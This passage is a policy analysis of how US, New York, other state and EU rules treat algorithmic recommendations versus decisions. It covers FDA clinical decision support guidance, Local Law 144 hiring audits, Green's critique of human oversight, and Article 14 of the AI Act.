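The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* contains a different test for the intelligence services. It treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The Austrian advisers had that opportunity, so their decisions would not have counted as entirely automated even if they had never disagreed with AMAS.

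## Medical software in the United States: when a recommendation counts as a directive

The EU's highest court judged SCHUFA's score by what lenders did with it, but American regulation of medical software depends mainly on what the maker intends the software to do. The words on a screen can therefore help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the product at all. The FDA has to establish whether the software is a medical "device". If it is, the maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it.

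### The four conditions

In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians choose what to do. The current guidance for makers, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists four conditions that exempt software has to meet:

1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
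2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

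Software that advises patients is always a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. Congress also let the health secretary withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

The statute doesn't specify whether a program's output that names one treatment is a recommendation or a directive, so the FDA had to decide.

### The line the FDA drew in 2022

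In a 2019 draft, the FDA proposed classifying software by whether it "drives" or "informs" a clinician's choices, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022). The FDA dropped that test in its final guidance of September 2022, which is reproduced in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), despite the title. Under the final guidance, software failed the recommendation condition if it provided "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". It could meet the condition if it listed several treatments, even with the best option first, but not if it named only one.

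The FDA's reason was automation bias. It argued that clinicians may be more likely to accept a single answer as correct, without considering other information, than to accept one item from a list. It excluded urgent uses for a similar reason, that clinicians don't have time to consider much else. Urgent software did not meet either the recommendation condition or the review condition.

The only research the FDA cited for this was a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings. The icing and crisis-hotline experiments give the argument some support, but they compared an instruction with a description, not with a list of options. Sivaraman and colleagues' study of sepsis care included displays that listed treatments and displays that recommended one, but it was too small to compare them reliably.

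The 2022 guidance was also strict about assessments. The FDA treated a risk score, or a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, as a specific output. A ranked list of glaucoma treatments could therefore be exempt, while software that identified patients with a possible opioid addiction was a device. Sarter and Schroeder had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their study of pilots, and preferred descriptive displays to ones that gave commands. But the FDA's position has some logic, because a risk score is also a single answer that a busy clinician may accept unchecked. Wrong scores misled clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

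### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The main change concerns software that offers a single recommendation. If "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA now "does not intend to enforce requirements" for devices, a policy it calls enforcement discretion.

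The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA did not change its reading of the statute. Software that names one treatment still fails the recommendation condition and is still a device. Its maker is relying on a policy that doesn't bind the FDA and that the agency could reverse without a change in the law.

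In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) showed makers how small changes can bring software back under oversight.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce | The FDA does oversee | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Too urgent for independent review |
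| Assigns a patient with chronic back pain to one course of care | Does the same for acute pain after an injury | Too urgent for independent review |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data | Analyses a signal |
| Drafts a report with a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the scan | Analyses an image |

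The advice could be worded identically on both sides of each row. The first row also shows that the FDA has become more lenient about assessments, since a risk score now qualifies for enforcement discretion. The risk score is an awkward fit because a probability isn't an "option" that a clinician can choose.

Covington notes that the FDA doesn't define how a maker should establish that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. The FDA hints at a test in one example, where software that usually lists several possible diagnoses may show only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The antibiotic example is harder to reconcile with a strict test, because more than one antibiotic will often treat the same infection.

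The FDA also removed its warning that automation bias may be more likely with a single output. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* describes the deletion as part of a significant but confusing change. The FDA kept its warning about urgent decisions and still cites the 2004 paper, but it cites no new research on single recommendations. It now considers urgency only under the review condition. That change alone didn't exempt any urgent software from oversight, because failing the review condition is enough to lose the exemption.

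In one example, the FDA changed little except the description of the output. The 2022 guidance classed software as a device if it used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy to identify a specific chemotherapy drug. The 2026 guidance treats software as exempt if it uses the same information to identify the patient as part of the group for which the FDA has approved a drug. An oncologist might read the two messages as much the same, but the newer version has to be consistent with the drug's approved labeling, so the FDA has already reviewed the basis for the match.

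### One sepsis calculation, three wordings

Suppose a hospital program estimates that Daniel, a patient with a fever, has a 30% chance of sepsis. It bases the estimate on his symptoms, a few laboratory results and one temperature reading, and shows doctors the guideline and facts behind it. The hospital might use the program on a ward round, when Daniel is stable and doctors have time to check the advice, or in the emergency department, where they have only minutes. The FDA hasn't ruled on this invented program, but its 2026 guidance implies the following.

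| Text on the screen | Ward round | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| "Options: start antibiotics, repeat the blood tests or monitor more closely" | Exempt | Device under FDA oversight |
| "Consider starting ceftriaxone" (an antibiotic) | Device, but no enforcement if this is the only appropriate option | Device under FDA oversight |
| "Sepsis alarm: treat now" | Device under FDA oversight | Device under FDA oversight |

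The list and the single suggestion differ in status only at the ward round. Under the 2022 guidance, the single suggestion would have been under full oversight there too. Even now, the maker might not qualify for enforcement discretion, which requires that only one option be appropriate. That would be hard to argue at a 30% risk, when some doctors would start antibiotics and others would wait for more tests. It would be much easier to argue at 95%, although the message on the screen might be the same.

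The alarm is a device in both settings because it calls for urgent action, and the FDA lists a sepsis alarm as an example. If the screen showed only "sepsis risk: 30%", the FDA would probably treat it like the score for heart disease and not enforce the rules for its use at the ward round. The agency would still oversee a score meant to guide treatment within hours.

In the emergency department, wording makes no difference to the program's status, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for any of the three messages. Sepsis often requires quick treatment, so the emergency column is probably more realistic. If the program analysed hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs that Daniel was deteriorating, the FDA would count the readings as a "pattern", and the program would be a device even if it only listed options.

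Rewording the output also doesn't make the calculation more accurate. If the program underestimates the risk for older patients, it does so under all three wordings. The wording might affect how often doctors notice the mistake, but the FDA's classification doesn't measure that.

### Softer wording or better explanations

Critics of the 2022 guidance said it encouraged makers to disguise recommendations. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports their argument that it forced developers to "engineer artificial choice" even where clinical guidelines clearly favoured one option. The maker of Daniel's program could put ceftriaxone first and add two options that hardly any doctor would choose. The doctor would get the same advice with more to read, and the maker would have a better chance of avoiding FDA oversight. If the treatment went wrong, the maker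 could also argue that the doctor had chosen from several options.

The argument for the rule is that listing more treatments isn't enough to exempt software. Two of the FDA's examples rank approved treatments based on the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and on results from a database of clinical studies. The software for cancer drugs is exempt because it gives doctors the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. The software for depression treatments is a device because it neither provides the full reports nor identifies the closest matches. Makers who want the exemption therefore have a reason to give doctors information they can check.

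Both incentives can affect the same product, since a program is exempt only if its recommendations take an acceptable form and have a reviewable basis. The 2026 revision weakens the incentive to add pointless options but keeps most of the incentive to explain, because single recommendations escape enforcement only if doctors can review their basis. That seems an improvement, provided that single recommendations don't cause much more automation bias than lists. The FDA did relax its expectations for explanations somewhat. In 2022 it asked makers to summarise the software's "logic or methods", and it now asks for the "general approach" at a level of detail that suits the user.

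Doctors may not review the basis for a recommendation even when they can. In the experiment with language models described earlier, physicians accepted wrong answers more often when a citation supported them. The FDA suggests that some software makers may need to test whether users can review their products' advice, but it doesn't require evidence that doctors catch errors in practice.

There is little direct evidence of how makers responded. McDermott's *FDA Issues Long-Awaited Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022) gives only a lawyers' forecast that the 2022 rules would bring more products under oversight. A survey of the same products before and after the January 2026 revision could test whether makers had been adding pointless options to avoid oversight. If they had, many should have switched to single recommendations after the revision, especially for conditions with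 one standard treatment.

### Software that diagnoses without a physician

Some software is meant to replace a physician's reading. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic take the photographs, and no eye specialist has to interpret them. If the program detects more than mild disease, it reports this and tells the clinic to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it reports a negative result and advises another test in 12 months. In the trial that the FDA considered, with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the program correctly identified about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without.

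IDx-DR analyses images, so no wording could qualify it for the exemption. Even if its message said "consider a referral" instead of "refer", there would still be no physician's reading to compare it with. The program determines the test result, but its advice on what to do next is still a recommendation, because someone has to arrange the appointment and the patient has to attend.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians and maintains their billing codes, sorts medical software into three classes, defined in Appendix S of its 2022 codes. The classes describe what the software does and don't assign liability, so the last column below combines ordinary malpractice principles with a separate AMA policy from 2019.

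| Class | What the software does | What the physician does | Who is expected to bear liability for a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions | Interprets the data and reports | Mainly the physician |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data to produce a clinically meaningful output | Interprets the output and reports | Mainly the physician |
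| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches a conclusion | Isn't involved at the time | The developer |

The AMA further divides autonomous software by how much a physician has to do afterwards. At the lowest level, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, which take effect only if a physician acts on them. At the middle level, it starts the process but alerts the physician, who can override it. At the highest level, it starts treatment, and a physician who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it. In the terms used here, software makes a recommendation at the lowest level and a decision at the highest, though the AMA calls both autonomous.

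The AMA argues that developers should be liable because they are best placed to manage the risk of a system failure or misdiagnosis. A clinic that buys IDx-DR has no specialist checking the program's diagnoses for errors. The developer has publicly accepted responsibility for those diagnoses and said that it carries malpractice insurance. But the AMA's policy isn't law, and the AMA represents physicians, who benefit when liability moves to developers. A court could still hold a clinic liable for using the program on an unsuitable patient or ignoring a positive result. Patients can also sue the makers of assistive and augmentative software over a defective product.

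This gives developers a reason to avoid the word "autonomous". If a physician has to sign off on each result, the developer can argue that the physician made the diagnosis, even if she rarely changes one. But a clinic without a specialist needs software that works without one, and the AMA has given autonomous retinal analysis its own billing code. A developer that wants that market has to accept more of the responsibility.

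### Chatbots and disclaimers

The FDA's rules assume that a maker knows roughly what its software will display, which is harder with generative AI because it composes its answers. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the agency proposes to rate each function by the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause and by what the function does, the latter on a four-step scale: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous.

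Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this scale would rate a bare risk score as less risky than a strongly worded recommendation to act. In 2022, the FDA had put risk scores and treatment directives in the same category. The scale would also treat the difference between describing and directing as a matter of degree, and would take possible harm into account.

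The same product could move along the scale during a conversation, as when a chatbot starts by explaining a patient's blood test and ends by telling her to stop taking a drug. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering how to assess risk across realistic conversations, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes information for patients any less directive. Such a disclaimer is only a role label, because a patient who reads "stop taking this drug" followed by "talk to your doctor" has still received an instruction and may act on it before she can get an appointment.

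The paper doesn't create new requirements, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that formal guidance is still to come. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so there is little experience with approved products to draw on.

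## New York's hiring law and other rules that turn on a human in the loop

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. It was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The same program can fall inside or outside the law depending on how much weight an employer gives its output. By contrast, whether the FDA oversees medical software depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do.

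### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", which are programs whose score, classification or recommendation an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. A rating of someone's technical skills can bring a program under the law, as can advice to interview her, even though neither is a decision and the rating doesn't name an action. Screening also counts as an employment decision, so the law can cover software that only sorts applications at the start.

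An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use without an audit is a separate violation.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 40/50, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other laws.

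### One résumé score, three employers

The Council left "substantially assist or replace" undefined. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined it in rules that took effect on 5 July 2023. An employer's use of a tool now counts only if the employer does one of three things:

1. It relies on the output alone.
2. It uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
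3. It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's own judgement.

Suppose three employers buy the same program, which scores résumés from 1 to 100.

| Employer | How it chooses whom to interview | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone who scores above 70 | Yes, the score is the only criterion |
| B | Score 40%, experience 30%, writing test 30% | Yes, the score is the heaviest criterion |
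| C | Score 30%, experience 35%, writing test 35% | No, unless the score overrules the rest |

The law would cover employer C if it rejected everyone who scored below 40, however well they did on the writing test. It would still cover employer A if a recruiter opened every application but went by the score alone, because the employer would still be relying solely on the output.

When a score is one of several criteria, the test is whether it has more weight than any other single criterion, whatever its share of the total. A score worth 45% is outside the law if an interview is worth 55%, but a score worth 25% is covered if five other criteria are worth 15% each. The law also doesn't apply if the score is one of three equally weighted criteria.

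A criterion's stated weight can also be a poor guide to how much it affects the outcome. If nearly all of C's applicants have the required experience and pass the writing test with similar marks, those two criteria hardly separate them. The score then determines who gets an interview, although C gives it only 30% of the weight. The rules don't specify how to measure weight. The CJEU's test for SCHUFA's credit score might well apply to C, because that court asked how strongly a score affects the outcome.

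DCWP's first draft, its *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022), had a slightly broader definition that included output an employer uses to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The final rules kept only "overrule". A manager who likes a candidate but becomes less keen after seeing a low score has modified her conclusion. Under the final rules, that influence alone does not bring a tool under the law, though it is one of the likelier ways for a score to affect a manager who still makes the choice herself. The research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, submitted during the second round of consultation, that the proposed definition was narrower than the Council had intended.

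### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) counts the documents that the law requires and that 155 students at Cornell University found on employers' websites in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
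| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers that hire for shops or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't have seen notices that employers sent by email.

These figures can't establish mass disobedience. An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, or might use it the way employer C does. It might not have heard of the law, might be waiting for an auditor, might have posted an audit where the students didn't find it, or might have decided not to publish one it has. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others aren't, but their websites look the same to a job seeker. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer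 is violating the law or is outside its scope.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers, because each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish that judgement. The 18 audits would mean that 90% of covered employers had published one if the law applied to only 20 of them, but 9% if it applied to 200.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. No one can check the 23 employers' answer without knowing how they weighted their tools' output.

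The published audits are hard to interpret too. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, which may mean that the tools were mostly fair or that employers withheld bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it, because the penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 is at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), according to *Null Compliance*, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

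### The comptroller's review and what followed

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, which is difficult when applicants can't tell whether the law covers the software that rejected them. New York State's comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

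DCWP had also examined what 32 companies had published and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that DCWP had few technical staff and didn't consistently ask the city's technology office for help deciding whether a tool was covered.

The 17 potential problems are better evidence of poor enforcement than the missing audits are, because the comptroller's staff had something to check against the law's requirements. They don't show how many of the employers that published no audit should have done so. Finding that out requires seeing how an employer uses its software. DCWP has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These could show, for example, whether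 employer C's managers really give the writing test more weight than the score.

The city has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a larger budget and more staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. Three city agencies have also issued a joint policy statement on AI enforcement, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The definition seems unchanged, since in July 2026 DCWP's rules page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), still listed the 2023 version as adopted.

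### How other rules draw the line

Other governments have faced the same question of how much an output must contribute before a rule applies, and they have answered it differently.

| Rule | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Output that is the only criterion, the heaviest one, or overrules other conclusions | In force |
| California, civil rights regulations | Tools that make an employment decision or help a person make one | In force since October 2025 |
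| California, privacy regulations | Tools that replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Apply from January 2027 |
| Connecticut, SB5 | Output that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision | Enacted in May 2026 |
| US federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21 | Output that is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | Issued in April 2025 |
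| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Hiring tools, except those with a limited role such as a "preparatory task" | Not yet applicable to hiring tools |

Employer C is outside New York's law, but California's civil rights regulations would cover its score because the score helps managers choose. The state's privacy regulations probably wouldn't, if a manager knows how to interpret the score, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. In Connecticut, a score worth 30% could be a substantial factor even though two other criteria count for more.

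The federal memorandum applies only to government agencies. If an agency hired as C does, it would be unclear whether the tool's output was a principal basis for its decisions, since an output can be "a" principal basis without being the main one. The EU's exception for preparatory tasks excludes systems that profile people, though it might otherwise cover an early sift of applications. A program that rates applicants' suitability from their personal data is almost certainly profiling them, so C's tool would be high-risk under the AI Act however little weight C gave it.

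Several of these rules have yet to take effect. According to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*, Colorado enacted its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act on 14 May 2026, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general's rules are still in draft. California's No Robo Bosses Act takes effect in July 2027 and requires a human in the loop when employers discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that "primarily" relies on software for such a decision must also tell the worker and name someone to contact. National Law Review says Connecticut's law starts in October 2026, while Nelson Mullins gives October 2027 for the rules on hiring tools.

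Congress could still override some state laws. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a nonbinding framework from March 2026 in which the White House asks Congress to pre-empt "unduly burdensome" state rules on AI.

Illinois's law depends less on how much weight an employer gives the output. Since January 2026, according to Nelson Mullins, employers there have violated civil rights law if their use of AI in employment decisions has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. An employer that gives a biased score less weight than another criterion may be able to avoid an audit in New York, but it could still be liable in Illinois if using the score leads to discriminatory hiring.

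### Green's case against human oversight

Many rules are looser or don't apply when a person makes the final choice, on the assumption that the person will catch the software's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 laws, bills, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world and argues that this assumption is mostly wrong.

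Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green points out that an agency can get around this by adding an employee who approves everything. Another 14 emphasize that staff keep their discretion. Green argues that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice.

The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it. They suggest that reviewers should be able to override the output, understand how the algorithm works and consider other information. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong outputs more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. People also tend to give more weight to whatever the algorithm measures, so a judge who sees a risk score may think more about risk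 and less about everything else without noticing.

Some of his evidence comes from real use of these tools. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override pretrial algorithms, but many of their overrides keep people in jail who were recommended for release. The judges are also often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score.

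The London figures clearly show misplaced trust, because researchers could check whether a match was right. Green's use of the judges' overrides is more open to dispute. He treats overriding a recommendation to release as harmful, but a judge might give more weight to missed court dates than the people who set the cut-off did. That wouldn't justify the racial difference, since a judge with stricter values should apply them to everyone.

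### Legitimacy and blame

Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a flawed tool seem safe to adopt. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If scores aren't allowed to change sentences, judges have no reason to see them, and if they are, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

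Green makes a similar argument about override rates. He thinks that if an agency trusts an algorithm only if staff keep correcting it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Some guidance instead treats frequent overrides as a sign of healthy oversight.

Oversight also moves blame to the person nearest the mistake. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more careful, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use and sell a system with that record. Austria's employment service could deflect blame in a similar way. It praised its program's precision but, when criticised, called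 the result a "second opinion". ICE could also deflect blame, because its officers formally made every custody decision even though they almost always followed advice to detain.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and letting the public review and reject the plan. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone.

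### When a reviewer improves the result

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and reply that it shows what happens when institutions oversee algorithms badly. They can argue that reviewers can do the job if they have enough time, information the software lacks and real authority to disagree, and if someone has tested whether they catch errors. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes. He also notes that people can do better if they make a preliminary choice before seeing the algorithm's.

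Testing matters because even a fairly good reviewer can make an accurate tool worse. Let e be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns. She reduces the number of errors only if

$$e > \frac{w}{c + w}$$

Suppose a recruiter corrects 60% of a program's wrong outputs and overturns 4% of its right ones. The recruiter then removes more errors than they add only if the program is wrong more than about 6% of the time (0.04/0.64).

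| In 1,000 applications | Program wrong 10% of the time | Program wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the recruiter | 100 | 50 |
| Errors she misses | 40 | 20 |
| Errors she adds | 36 | 38 |
| Errors with the recruiter | 76 | 58 |

She is equally careful in both columns, but the second has fewer mistakes for her to find and more right answers she could wrongly change. An institution that replaced its program with a better one would therefore need to test its reviewers again. The calculation counts all errors as equally bad, which an employer might not. It also requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done. Employers could instead test reviewers with planted applications whose correct treatment several experts had agreed on in advance.

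Time is perhaps the easiest condition to quantify. The hospital system NYU Langone wrote in its comments on the draft rules, which DCWP published, that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a year and needed data analytics to process them. If a person spent five minutes on each application, the review would take about 30,700 hours, or a year's work for roughly 15 full-time staff. At 30 seconds each, two people could do it, but they would have little chance to notice what the software had missed.

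Authority is harder to secure, because the usual safeguards can undermine it. Green suggests that researchers study rules that require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. ICE required both, so officers who wanted to release someone had extra work and could be overruled. An employer could avoid this bias by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the software.

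### What recent experiments add

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support parts of both positions. In a test by Mastrianni and colleagues, trauma clinicians rarely gave up a right answer because of wrong advice. Most had already reached an answer before the advice appeared, an arrangement Green considers promising.

However, the physicians in the 2026 study of language models had also answered first, and they gave up right answers much more often. Answering first is evidently not enough to protect people from bad advice. The two groups faced different questions and kinds of advice, so the difference might have other causes.

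The trial that NEJM Clinician summarised also gives some newer support to Green's doubts about training. Physicians who had taken a course on AI were still susceptible to ChatGPT's flawed suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

None of these experiments involved hiring, and none compared reviewers given time, independent information, authority and regular testing with reviewers who lacked them. The claim that oversight works under those conditions is therefore plausible but largely untested, while there is a good deal of evidence that oversight often fails without them.

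### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains one of the most detailed oversight requirements. Under Article 14, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
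- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

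These articles cover much of what defenders of oversight ask for. California's privacy regulations also require the reviewer to understand the output and have the power to change the result. Both go further than New York's rules, which let an employer avoid the audit by giving the score less weight than another criterion, even if no one is competent to question the score.

Article 14's main gap is in testing. It sets no error rate that reviewers must meet and prescribes no test of their performance, though Green's evidence on training suggests that people can be aware of automation bias without resisting it. The word "effectively" could be read as requiring proof that reviewers catch mistakes. Unless regulators or courts read it that way, an employer could train its recruiters, give them an override button and never learn how many of the program's wrong rejections they let through.
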